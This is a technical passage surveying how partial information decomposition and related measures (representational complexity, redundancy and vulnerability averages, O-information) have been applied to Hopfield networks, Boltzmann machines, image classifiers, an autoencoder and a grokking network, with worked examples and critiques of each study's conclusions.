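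BROJA, $I_{min}$ and MMI had to agree here, apart from small effects of binning. The output is the sign of the recurrent signal $R$, so $T$ adds no information about the output once $R$ is known. In any nonnegative decomposition, $I(Y;T)$ must therefore be redundant and the rest must be unique to $R$. This means that redundancy in this network measures the accuracy of recall in bits. For example, if outputs and pattern elements are +1 half the time and a neuron is wrong 10% of the time, 0.531 bits are redundant and 0.469 bits are unique to $R$.

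The second part of the study uses redundancy as a training goal. During training, the correct pattern element, $T$, influences the output with a fixed strength of 2.3. Before the network has learned anything, this influence alone makes the output correct about 91% of the time, and the information is unique to $T$. Redundancy grows as the neuron adjusts its recurrent weights so that the other neurons' signals favour the same output. When $T$ is switched off for testing, the recurrent signal can produce the pattern by itself.

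The capacity figures for networks of 100 neurons are:

| Training rule or goal | Capacity (patterns per neuron) |
| --- | --- |
| Classical rule | 0.14 |
| Joint mutual information, $I(Y;R,T)$ | 0.85 |
| Redundancy | 1.59 |
| Mutual information with the target, $I(Y;T)$ | 1.62 |
| Best two optimized mixtures | 1.68 and 1.70 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2 |

Maximizing redundancy increases capacity more than tenfold, but so does maximizing $I(Y;T)$, which requires no PID. The study explains that $I(Y;T)$ works because it is the sum of redundancy and the unique information of $T$. Below capacity, maximizing it also maximizes redundancy. Above capacity, $I(Y;T)$ remains high while redundancy and recall both decline. PID therefore helps explain when the simpler goal stops working. Maximizing co-information or the information from the recurrent signal alone stored no patterns.

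Makkeh and colleagues reached a capacity of only 0.35 with almost the same goal. According to the appendix, most of the increase to 1.59 came from removing randomness during testing, fixing the strength of the target signal at 2.3, and using a better optimization algorithm. This signal strength may need adjusting for larger networks. With 800 neurons, capacity fell to about 1.41 at a strength of 2.3, compared with about 1.66 at a strength of 3.

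The figure of 1.59 also measures only whether a network can keep a stored pattern, which is a narrower test than recall from a damaged cue. The researchers started each network in the stored pattern and checked whether it stayed there, with an average similarity above 0.95 (about 2.5% wrong elements). In separate tests with damaged patterns, networks trained with the redundancy goal or the other methods tolerated almost no errors above a load of about 0.8, so a network at a load of 1.5 can hardly repair a damaged pattern even though it can keep an intact one.

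### Inputs without names

In each of these experiments, researchers could say what a neuron's output meant because they already knew what its inputs meant. A neuron in the Hopfield network stands for the seventh element of a pattern because its target signal was the seventh element. The pyramidal cells in the slices received currents from electrodes, so the 35.6% synergy describes how they combined two currents, not anything a rat might perceive.

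This limitation becomes serious in deeper layers of a network. A plot of a first-layer neuron's weights may show a bar because its inputs are pixels, but a tenth-layer neuron's inputs are other neurons. A result such as "mostly unique to group 1" then helps to name the neuron only if someone has already worked out what group 1 encodes. An ordinary hidden neuron also has no separate contextual input, so researchers would have to define the groups themselves.

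One might instead try to infer which goal a neuron in an existing network is effectively maximizing, which Makkeh and colleagues list as an open question for both brains and artificial networks. The optimized Hopfield mixtures suggest that the answer may not be unique. One has a coefficient of −0.27 for the unique information of the target signal and the other has +0.48, yet their capacities, 1.68 and 1.70, are within each other's margin of error. One could not tell from capacity alone whether the neurons in such a network had been trained to increase or reduce that unique information.

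## A Boltzmann machine and a small image classifier, decomposed neuron by neuron

We can use all the neurons of a hidden layer as sources and ask how they share information about a target outside the layer, instead of dividing one neuron's output among its inputs. Two early studies analyzed small image-recognition networks this way. Both used a human label as the target, so they show what such an analysis gains from labels.

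### Pairs of neurons in a Boltzmann machine

*The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017) studies restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a visible layer and a hidden layer, with connections between the layers but none within them. Each neuron is binary and fires with a probability that depends on its weighted inputs. Training makes the network assign high probabilities to the examples in its training data, which also allows it to generate new ones.

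A generative model like this can learn from images alone, but Tax and colleagues used a version with extra visible neurons for the digit's label, which was also the target of their decompositions. Their formula for sampling a hidden neuron takes both the pixels and the label as inputs. If they supplied the label while measuring, some of a neuron's information about the digit came directly from the label rather than from the image.

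They trained 100 Boltzmann machines with 20 hidden neurons each on handwritten digits and saved snapshots during training. Twenty neurons are far too many sources for a full decomposition, so they sampled pairs of neurons and decomposed each pair's information with $I_{min}$. They then subtracted the average result for shuffled data and averaged over pairs.

Redundancy was the largest part of the information at first, but it later declined and unique information overtook it. Synergy and the pair's total information rose throughout. Tax and colleagues report the same pattern with BROJA and $I_{ccs}$. The later phase is the safer finding, because $I_{min}$ never assigns more unique information than BROJA does. However, they add the two neurons' unique information together, so the sum can exceed redundancy even when each neuron has less unique information than the two share.

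The average entropy of individual neurons quickly rose to 0.8–0.9 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. About halfway through the measured period, the neurons split into two groups. Around half kept gaining information about the digit, while the information in the others fell back to low values, even though the whole network kept improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that training may have got stuck in local optima, or that some neurons came to contribute mainly in combination with others.

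These changes happen very early. Most of a normal training run comes afterward, when the error falls slowly, and Tax and colleagues saw nothing unusual in that phase.

They also trained networks with up to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% with 20 neurons to about 5% with 500, but the average neuron carried less information about the digit in larger networks. Within pairs of neurons, the information unique to one neuron fell in bits but rose as a share of the pair's total. For larger groups, they measured synergy, the information available only from the whole group. Its share peaked at a larger network size for larger groups, which suggests that bigger networks spread information over more neurons.

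Tax and colleagues conclude that neurons in small networks learn more specific information about features of the input. This goes beyond their measurements, which cover only information about the ten digit classes. A neuron that detects closed loops and one that detects slanted strokes could carry equal amounts of information about the digit. "Unique" information is information that one neuron has and its partner lacks, so it may still be present in any of the other 18 neurons.

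Two of the measurements, the entropy of each neuron and the mutual information between pairs of neurons, don't need labels. The mutual information rose, peaked just as redundancy about the digit began to decline, and fell back to nearly zero. So without labels, we could have seen the neurons become similar and then different, but not whether the differences had anything to do with digits.

### The number of neurons needed

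Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks with quantized activations so that a layer's information would be well defined. They decomposed whole layers of five neurons to find out how many neurons, on average, an observer must read at the same time to obtain a piece of information about the label.

They first define the degree of synergy $m$ of an atom as the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides its information. The atom {1}{23} has degree 1 because neuron 1 is enough. The atom {12}{345} has degree 2. Representational complexity $C$ is the average degree, weighted by the information $\Pi_\alpha$ in each atom $\alpha$:

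$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha$$

If no atom is negative, $C$ ranges from 1, when all the information is available from single neurons, to $n$, when it is available only from the complete layer. $C$ is undefined if the layer carries no information about the target. With two neurons, redundant and unique information count once and synergy counts twice, so $C = 1 + \mathrm{Syn}/I(T;S_1,S_2)$.

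Ehrlich and colleagues calculated $C$ with the shared-exclusions measure for several small codes with equally likely classes. They note that the definition also works with other redundancy measures, so the table adds the values for $I_{min}$ and MMI.

| Code | Shared exclusions | $I_{min}$ | MMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot, 4 classes: one neuron per class | 1 | 1 | 1.84 |
| One-hot, 16 classes | 1 | 1 | 7.07 |
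| Duplicated binary, 4 classes: two neurons for each of two binary digits | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Full binary, 16 classes: four neurons, one per binary digit | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels, split into low and high | 1.89 | 2 | 2 |
| The same with three neurons (parity) | 2.83 | 3 | 3 |

The MMI column is easy to calculate because, under MMI, the information available from $k$ or fewer neurons is the most that any group of $k$ carries. In the four-class one-hot code, the best single neuron carries 0.811 bits, the best pair 1.5 bits, and any three neurons all 2 bits, so $C$ is (0.811 × 1 + 0.689 × 2 + 0.5 × 3)/2 = 1.84. The same rule works for $I_{min}$ if we apply it to each class separately. Here $C$ is 1, because each class has a neuron that identifies it with certainty. MMI doesn't reflect this because it compares only averages over all classes.

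Ehrlich and colleagues conclude from the binary codes that a layer close to its maximum capacity must store some information synergistically. This conclusion depends on the measure. Each neuron in the full binary code holds one bit that is independent of the bits in the other neurons. A measure with the identity property, under which independent bits share nothing, could count all four bits as unique, and $C$ would be 1. The same code can therefore have a complexity of 1, 1.67 or 2.5.

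### A noisy neighbour

For the XOR code, $C$ falls short of the 2 one might expect, which Ehrlich and colleagues attribute to the shared-exclusions measure. The shortfall is larger when the neurons have only two levels, because the measure counts 0.415 of the 1 bit as synergy, so $C$ is 1.415.

A much simpler layer has the same value. Suppose neuron 1 always equals a binary label and neuron 2 is an unrelated coin flip. Neuron 1 alone is enough to determine the label, so $C$ should be 1.

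When both neurons are 0, the two observers of the shared-exclusions measure know that at least one neuron is 0. Three combinations remain possible, and the label is 0 in two of them. The shared knowledge raises the probability of the correct label from 1/2 to 2/3, so the measure counts $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits as redundant. Neuron 2 carries no information by itself, so its unique information must be −0.415 bits. Neuron 1 has 0.585 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.415 bits are synergy. This makes $C$ 1.415, the same as for the XOR of two binary neurons.

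If neuron 2 stopped changing, $C$ would fall to 1, although the label could still be read in the same way. Under $I_{min}$ and MMI, $C$ is 1 whether or not neuron 2 changes. So when $C$ falls during training, label information may have moved into single neurons, or activity unrelated to the label may have decreased. Ehrlich and colleagues report $C$ only with shared exclusions, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

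### Digits and photographs

Their main network has seven fully connected layers and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Three successive layers have only five neurons each, because five is the practical limit for a full decomposition. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, later found a faster way to calculate atoms and used it on five frequency bands of brain activity. But the method does not reduce the number of atoms, so six sources are still too many.

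Each neuron in the digit network had eight activation levels. Across 20 runs from different starting weights, average accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. In the three five-neuron layers, $C$ fell during training and was lower in later layers than in earlier ones.

The hidden layers did not merely take on the complexity of the output layer. The output layer used a one-hot code, whose complexity is 1, so the hidden layers becoming more like it could have explained the fall in $C$. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained the same network to give its answer as a four-digit binary number, which for ten classes has a complexity of 1.46. After a brief rise around epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), $C$ fell again and ended below 1.46 in the hidden layers.

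A second network classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. It had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, the last two of which had five neurons each. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 99.9% on the training images but only 68.9% on the test images. In the two small layers, $C$ stayed level or rose slightly until about epoch 10 and then fell to nearly 1. $C$ was again lower in the later layer.

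A value of $C$ close to 1 means that nearly all the label information can be read from one neuron at a time, though perhaps from different neurons for different images. But $C$ describes the layer as a whole and doesn't change when the neurons are reordered, so it does not identify the neuron that reveals a given class. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that shared exclusions would also allow a separate $C$ for each class, which could show that some classes have simpler codes than others.

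All these values describe the training images, which Ehrlich and colleagues treated as the complete population, so they had no sampling error to correct. Late in training, $C$ was consistently higher on the test images than on the training images. The difference was especially large when they gave the digits random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. With those labels, accuracy reached 30% on the training images and stayed at chance, about 10%, on the test images.

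Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that $C$ could help researchers study overfitting, but limited data alone may explain the gap for the random labels. The test labels were random too, so the activations could not carry any real information about them. Any information in the estimate is sampling error, which shows up mostly as synergy and so raises $C$. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 joint states, and there were only 60,000 test images.

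### Layers with more than five neurons

To analyze a wider layer, Ehrlich and colleagues sampled neurons from a ten-neuron layer of the digit network, this time with four activation levels. For each of 20 runs, they drew five neurons at random 26 times. $C$ fell during training here too, but varied widely between samples.

More seriously, the value of $C$ computed from a sample of neurons is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. If the label is the parity of all ten neurons, five of them carry no information about it, so the sample misses the most complex information. But two sampled neurons might encode a bit as their XOR while a neuron outside the sample encodes the same bit by itself, in which case the bit has degree 2 in the sample but degree 1 in the layer. Tax and colleagues' pairs have the same problem.

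The alternative is to keep all the neurons and merge them into groups, each of which counts as one source. If every group contains $d$ neurons and $\tilde C$ is the complexity calculated from the groups, then

$$\tilde C \le C \le d\,\tilde C$$

A piece of information that requires $m$ neurons requires at most $m$ groups, because those neurons belong to at most $m$ groups. Information available from $k$ groups requires at most $kd$ neurons, because the groups contain only that many. A bit in a single neuron reaches the first limit, since it has degree 1 before and after grouping. The parity of all $d$ neurons in one group reaches the second, since it has degree $d$ before grouping and 1 after.

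With the ten neurons merged into five pairs, a grouped value of 1.2 would mean that the true $C$ is between 1.2 and 2.4. If we merged 500 neurons into five groups, the same grouped value would mean that $C$ could be anywhere from 1.2 to 120. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become too loose for large networks.

The proof also requires every atom to be nonnegative, which shared exclusions do not guarantee when the target is a label. The noisy neighbour's unique information, at −0.415 bits, is one such negative atom. The bounds are therefore not strictly proven for the ten-neuron layer under the measure that Ehrlich and colleagues used. They observed that the grouped complexity fell during training in much the same way as in the five-neuron layers.

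### Choosing neurons at random

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, avoid choosing a redundancy measure. They calculate the average uncertainty about the target after observing $k-1$ neurons, over all groups of that size, and subtract the average uncertainty after observing $k$. The difference is the information of order $k$:

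$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k-1}}\sum_{|B|=k-1}H(T|S_B)\;-\;\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{|A|=k}H(T|S_A)$$

The orders add up to the total information and are never negative. Ehrlich and colleagues used them to calculate an average order for each layer as an alternative to $C$. In the digit network, this average fell only during the first epochs, stayed higher than $C$, and did not consistently decrease from layer to layer.

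The two measures answer different questions. $C$ describes an observer who knows which neurons to read, whereas the average order describes one who picks neurons at random. Compare two layers of five neurons that each carry one bit about the label:

| Layer | $C$ (any nonnegative decomposition) | Average order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron holds the bit, and the other four never change | 1 | 3 |
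| Any two neurons together reveal the bit, and no single neuron reveals anything | 2 | 2 |

An observer who picks neurons at random needs three on average to find the right one in the first layer, while any two are enough in the second. So the first layer is simpler by $C$ but more complex by the average order. Since real layers can differ in how widely they duplicate information, the two measures may rank them differently.

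Reing and colleagues acknowledge that their first-order term mixes redundant and unique information, and they consider this unavoidable with so few terms. This mixing is a serious problem for studying a single neuron, because the decomposition spreads a bit that only one neuron holds evenly over all the orders. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer $C$ partly because they would intuitively expect a steady decrease through the layers. Matching that expectation is weak evidence for a measure, since the expectation itself is in question.

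Other measures also don't order the layers the same way. Ehrlich and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension, a label-free measure of roughly how many directions activations vary in around a typical point. It rose at the start of training and then fell, but showed no consistent order between layers. *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance* uses the O-information and reports mostly redundancy in a classifier's first layer and mostly synergy in its last. This doesn't contradict the fall in $C$, because the O-information measures the net balance of redundancy and synergy, which is a different quantity. But it does mean that "later layers are less synergistic" is not a general finding.

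### Replacing the class label

Ehrlich and colleagues suggest using the whole input as the target in future work, to compare task-relevant information with irrelevant information. The bounds for grouped neurons would then hold when the input determines every activation, because shared exclusions give no negative atoms in that case.

But $C$ would then no longer depend on what the neurons respond to, just as a single unit's information about the complete input does not. Four independent neurons, each active half the time, would have a complexity of 1.67 whatever they detected, the same as in the full binary code. With two neurons and BROJA, synergy about the complete input is always zero, so $C$ would be 1 for any network without noise.

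The network's own prediction is a more promising target, and every layer determines it completely. At the end of training, the result on the training images would hardly change, because predictions and labels agree on 99.9% of them. Early in training, when the two often differ, $C$ would describe how a layer carries the prediction. With random labels, the activations on the test images would carry information about the prediction, since they determine it even when it is wrong.

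This still relies on ten classes that people chose and the network learned from labels. A language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens, and the sampling error in synergy grows with the number of possible target values, so researchers would have to merge tokens into a few categories. Their choice of categories would act as a new set of labels.

No published study appears to have calculated $C$ for the complete input or the model's own prediction. The closest is *Shannon observables*, which uses the input image as the target for an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It counts how many neurons can each supply a piece of information on their own and how many are necessary for it, rather than the smallest number that is enough.

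## Whole layers of a classifier and an autoencoder, without choosing a redundancy definition

Representational complexity requires a redundancy measure and becomes impractical to compute beyond about five neurons. *Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025; retitled *Shannon observables* in November 2026) presents two other averages that avoid both problems. It applies them to layers of up to 2,048 neurons, including those of an autoencoder trained on face images without labels.

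### Two averages that every decomposition shares

An atom's degree of redundancy is the number of sources that can each provide its information alone. It is 3 for {1}{2}{3}, 1 for {1}{23} and 0 for {12}. An atom's degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss alone would destroy its information. It is 2 for {12}, because both sources are needed, and 1 for {12}{13}, because only source 1 belongs to both groups.

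Averaging over all atoms, weighted by how much information each one holds, gives

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(T;S_i)}{I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(T;S_i|S_{-i})}{I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)}$$

where $S_{-i}$ stands for all the sources except source $i$.

The formula for $\bar r$ follows from the fact that $I(T;S_i)$ is the sum of all the atoms that source $i$ can provide by itself. If we add these sums over all sources, each atom is counted once for every source that can provide it by itself, and this number is its degree of redundancy. With two sources, for example, the total is 2 Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂, and the synergistic atom doesn't appear. Dividing by the total information gives the average degree of redundancy, $\bar r$. The derivation of $\bar v$ is the same, except that it uses $I(T;S_i|S_{-i})$, which is the sum of all the atoms that need source $i$.

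Neither derivation uses a redundancy measure. Changing the measure moves information between atoms, but it must leave the mutual informations unchanged, and the averages depend only on those. In the AND gate, $\bar r$ is (0.311 + 0.311)/0.811 = 0.77, whether we count all of each input's information as redundant or none of it.

For $n$ sources, the calculation needs one information term for all the sources together, $n$ terms for the individual sources, and $n$ terms that each leave out one source. Ten neurons therefore require only 21 terms.

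| Three sources | Sum of single informations | Sum of conditional informations | Joint information | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy: each source equals a one-bit target | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| XOR: the target is the parity of three coin flips | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unique: the target is three coin flips, one in each source | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared secret: any two sources reveal the target | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |

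The last row shows why two averages are necessary. Synergistic information is always vulnerable when there are only two sources, but not always when there are three. Let the secret $s$ and a random number $a$ each be 0, 1 or 2, and let the three sources hold the remainders of $a$, $a+s$ and $a+2s$ after division by 3. No source alone reveals anything about $s$, so the information is synergistic. But any two sources determine $s$, so we can lose any one of the three without losing information about it.

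If no atom is negative, $\bar r$ below 1 means that at least a share $1-\bar r$ of the information is synergistic, and $\bar r$ above 1 means that at least a share $(\bar r-1)/(n-1)$ is available from two or more single sources. At $\bar r = 3$, the second lower bound is half the information for five neurons but only 0.1% for 2,048.

Averages can also hide opposite roles of individual neurons. In an example from the 2026 revision, the target has two bits. The first bit is the XOR of neurons 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4 each hold a copy of the second. Both averages are 1, the same value they would have if every neuron held its own unique part. The individual terms show that neurons 1 and 2 carry nothing alone but are indispensable, while neurons 3 and 4 carry one bit each and are dispensable. The terms are therefore more useful than their average for questions about a single unit.

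### The redundancy-synergy index

Neuroscientists had long used a closely related quantity, the redundancy-synergy index. In the sign convention of Gutknecht and colleagues, it is

$$\mathrm{RSI} = \sum_i I(T;S_i) - I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n) = (\bar r - 1)\,I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

Positive values indicate redundancy, and for two sources the index equals the co-information. *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues) and *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) subtract in the opposite order, so in those papers positive values indicate synergy.

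For more than two sources, the index weights redundancy and synergy unequally. Information that $k$ neurons can each provide alone counts $k-1$ times, while synergistic information counts once, however many neurons are needed to obtain it. In a layer of five neurons, one bit that every neuron provides cancels four bits of synergy. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore add a dual index, $(1-\bar v)\,I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)$, which gives more weight to information that depends on many neurons.

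Chechik and colleagues recorded 16 cells in the auditory midbrain of cats and 19 in the auditory cortex while playing sounds based on bird calls. No short stretch of sound occurred twice, so they sorted 50-millisecond windows into 32 clusters by frequency pattern and used the cluster as the target, which meant nobody had to name the sounds. The midbrain cells carried about ten times as much information as the cortical cells but were more redundant. The redundancy in single spikes became significant only in groups of more than ten cells, so an analysis of pairs would have missed it.

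Because they had not recorded the cells simultaneously, they had to assume that cells respond independently of one another to a given sound. Under this assumption, the index cannot show net synergy, so the study compares only amounts of redundancy.

### A seven-bit code and a digit classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues first tested the averages on a system with known probabilities, a Hamming (7,4) code sent through a noisy channel. The code adds three parity bits to a four-bit message, and the channel flips each of the seven bits with a fixed probability. The received bits are the sources, and one message bit is the target.

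Without noise, $\bar r$ is 1, because the bit can be read directly only from its own position, and $\bar v$ is 0, because the bit can be reconstructed from the other positions. If the channel flips 10% of the bits, the formulas give $\bar r$ = 0.75 and $\bar v$ = 0.93. At least a quarter of the information then comes only from combining bits, and losing any position removes some of the information, since every received bit helps to correct errors in the others.

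For the image classifier, they reused ten digit-classification networks from Ehrlich and colleagues' study, each with three layers of five neurons. They again used the correct digit as the target and treated the training images as the complete population.

In all three layers, $\bar r$ rose sharply in the first epoch. It then changed little in the first two layers but continued to rise in the last. Vulnerability fell during training and ended lower in the two later layers than in the first. The trends were the same with six or ten activation levels instead of eight.

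These results add information that the fall in representational complexity cannot provide, because that measure approaches 1 both when a single neuron holds the only copy of some information and when many neurons hold copies. Gutknecht and colleagues conclude that their networks develop copies, but a rise in $\bar r$ could also reflect less synergy, and only values above 1 require copies. Riedl and Rosas suggest that increasingly capable systems generally shift from redundancy to synergy when resources are limited, whereas this small classifier moved in the opposite direction as it learned.

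### Predicting the damage from one lost neuron

Each neuron's contribution to the average vulnerability is

$$v_i = \frac{I(T;S_i|S_{-i})}{I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)}$$

$v_i$ is the share of the layer's information that is lost when neuron $i$ is removed. To compare it with the effect of ablation, Gutknecht and colleagues set each of the 150 neurons in the three layers of the ten networks to zero, one at a time, and recorded the drop in test accuracy. The rank correlations between $v_i$ and this drop were 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers.

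None of five common measures of a neuron's importance correlated significantly with the damage in every layer. For example, the correlations for the size of a neuron's incoming weights were 0.36, −0.25 and 0.27.

A theorem partly explains this success. Removing neuron $i$ reduces the information about $T$ available to even the best possible decoder of the remaining neurons by exactly $v_i\,I(T;S_1,\dots,S_n)$ bits. If $T$ is one of ten equally common digits and the loss is half a bit, any such decoder must misclassify at least 5.7% of the digits. The network can do worse, because its later layers keep the weights they learned with all five neurons present. But the theorem does not guarantee that the network ever used the lost information, because its later layers may be an imperfect decoder.

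In another experiment, they switched off one randomly chosen neuron in a layer for each example during training. This lowered the layer's vulnerability and made the network more resistant to later ablations.

For a single unit, $v_i$ is probably the most useful number in the study. It requires no redundancy measure, and a physical intervention can test it. But it combines unique and synergistic information, and it doesn't show which digits the unit helps recognize.

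It also becomes less informative in wide layers. The number of terms grows only linearly, but the joint term involves every neuron. With hundreds of neurons, almost every training image produces a unique activation pattern. An observer with a table of all the patterns could look up the digit even after losing any one neuron, so vulnerability would be close to zero however well the network classified. If we treat the images as a sample rather than the whole population, limited data inflate the joint term most, which makes $\bar r$ too low.

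### An autoencoder for faces

Gutknecht and colleagues' autoencoder passes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels through three convolutional layers to a narrow bottleneck layer of 12, 16, 20 or 128 neurons. Three more convolutional layers then rebuild the image. Every neuron again has eight levels. The researchers trained ten networks with each bottleneck size for 1,000 epochs on 100,000 images that they made by mirroring and slightly rotating photographs of faces.

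The target is the input image as a whole, treated as a variable with 100,000 equally likely values, one for each training image. It is not the person's name, the reconstructed image or any feature of the face.

With 128 bottleneck neurons, $\bar r$ rose within the first epoch in every layer except the first and then stayed nearly constant. It was higher in the rebuilding layers than in the layers of the same size before the bottleneck. Vulnerability was zero in all layers, to within numerical error. Among the narrower bottlenecks, those with fewer neurons had less redundancy and more vulnerability. The average squared reconstruction error rose from 0.017 with 20 neurons to 0.021 with 12.

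Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that a layer with spare capacity encodes its information more redundantly. The autoencoder's layers after the bottleneck would have more spare capacity because the bottleneck loses some information about the image.

However, part of the pattern follows from the choice of target. Identifying one of 100,000 images takes only $\log_2 100{,}000$ = 16.6 bits, so no layer can carry more than that about the target. Even 12 neurons with eight levels can carry up to 36 bits in total. If every neuron carries 2 bits about the target and each bottleneck identifies every image, $\bar r$ is 24/16.6 = 1.4 for 12 neurons, 2.4 for 20 and 15.4 for 128, because the sum includes more neurons. The bottleneck could also discard many visual details and still distinguish all the images. The rebuilding layers would then carry as much information about this target as the earlier layers,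 and their higher $\bar r$ would need another explanation.

Like other measures of information about the complete input, $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ do not depend on what the images look like. Two photographs of one person count as no more alike than photographs of two strangers. The autoencoder study therefore cannot show that a neuron encodes hair colour or the angle of a head. It does show that the method works without labels on large layers, and it describes how widely those layers spread the information that distinguishes images.

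These averages can also mislead when the total information is small. Early in training, vulnerability in the narrow bottlenecks briefly jumped to about 1 while the total was very small, below one bit in some runs. A few neurons that had stopped being constant could then supply nearly all of it. Both averages are ratios, so they should always be reported with the total.

Gutknecht and colleagues also analyzed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 54 resting people. The target was the next moment of activity in one of 62 cortical regions, and the sources were the past activity of the other 61. They counted only information that the region's own past did not provide, and estimated it with a linear Gaussian model. Regions for sensation and movement received the most redundant input. Vulnerability was low everywhere but somewhat higher in association areas, which combine signals from several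 senses. This target also required no labels. A linear model may miss part of the information flow, and individuals differed considerably.

### Total correlation and O-information

We can go further and drop the target altogether. The total correlation of a group of units is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_i H(S_i) - H(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

It is zero when the units are independent. The dual total correlation is the part of the joint entropy that is not confined to single units:

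$$\mathrm{DTC} = H(S_1,\dots,S_n) - \sum_i H(S_i|S_{-i})$$

*Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) defines the O-information as total correlation minus dual total correlation, $\Omega = \mathrm{TC} - \mathrm{DTC}$. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Three copies of a coin flip have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, so $\Omega$ is +1. Two flips and their XOR have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 2 bits, so $\Omega$ is −1. For any two units, $\Omega$ is zero because both correlations equal the mutual information.

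Total correlation is also part of the redundancy-synergy index. Chechik and colleagues show that, when positive values mean redundancy, the index equals the neurons' total correlation minus their average total correlation given the target. We can calculate the first term without labels, but the second requires a target because it measures how much the neurons still vary together when the target is fixed.

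If the target is the complete input to a noise-free network, the second part vanishes because the input fixes every activation. The two averages then become

$$\bar r = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{TC}}{H(S_1,\dots,S_n)}, \qquad \bar v = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{DTC}}{H(S_1,\dots,S_n)}$$

so we could calculate them from the activations without using the input at all. The autoencoder is not quite noise-free, because it rounds each activation randomly to one of the two nearest levels. Apart from this noise, its redundancy and vulnerability describe only how the neurons' activations overlap.

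### Neurons in a network that suddenly generalizes

Some networks show what researchers call grokking: they first memorize their training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learn to solve new ones. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used the O-information to track the hidden neurons of such a network.

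The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. It had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and was trained on 40% of all possible sums. Clauw and colleagues grouped neurons with similar activations into ten clusters and calculated $\Omega$ for every combination of clusters. They used the lowest value as their measure of synergy and the highest as their measure of redundancy. These calculations did not use the correct answers.

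With a weak penalty on large weights (weight decay of 0.1), redundancy was high at first. It then fell rapidly as synergy rose, after which both fell and rose again. Finally, synergy declined and redundancy grew as accuracy on new sums improved. With a stronger penalty (weight decay of 2), the network went directly from the first rise in synergy to this last phase and generalized sooner.

Clauw and colleagues also report that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. Networks with penalties of 0.1 and 2 had this peak and later generalized, while networks with penalties of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and never generalized. The comparison covers only a few settings, and a penalty strong enough to prevent learning may well suppress synergy too. Clauw and colleagues say the prediction needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests.

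Clauw and colleagues rescaled each variable to a Gaussian distribution and calculated entropies from the pairwise correlations. Like other Gaussian estimates, this one misses the synergy of an XOR but detects synergy when one variable is roughly the sum of two independent others. For example, if two independent variables are Gaussian with variance 1 and the third is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1, $\Omega$ is −0.21 bits. The peaks therefore reflect additive relations like this, and the method could have missed a purely XOR-like code.

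*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour estimator instead, which can detect nonlinear relations. It applies the O-information to three scores recorded during training, not to hidden units, so it doesn't test whether the neurons' synergy was real.

Without a target, the O-information also cannot show whether the clusters jointly encode the answer, one of the two numbers, or something irrelevant to the task. To find out whether the synergistic clusters mattered, Clauw and colleagues trained them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With a penalty of 2, these smaller networks generalized in fewer epochs than the full network. But in the networks that went directly to the synergy peak, the neurons outside the synergistic clusters did not perform much worse when trained alone, so high synergy did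 not clearly identify the neurons needed for the solution.

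## Synergy between brain regions and between attention heads of language models

The O-information describes units without any target, but if we record the units over time, their own future activity can serve as one. Researchers have used this approach to rank regions of the human brain, and later attention heads of language models, from most redundant to most synergistic.

### Sixteen atoms from past to future

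Mediano, Rosas and Carhart-Harris (2019) introduced integrated information decomposition (ΦID) in *Beyond integrated information*. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) described it more fully in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*.

Suppose we record two units at regular time steps. The information that their present state carries about their next state is the time-delayed mutual information:

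$$\mathrm{TDMI} = I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

An ordinary PID with the two present values as sources and the joint future as the target would show where the information comes from but not where it goes. Information that only unit 1 holds now might next be in unit 1 alone, in unit 2 alone, in each of them separately, or only in the two jointly.

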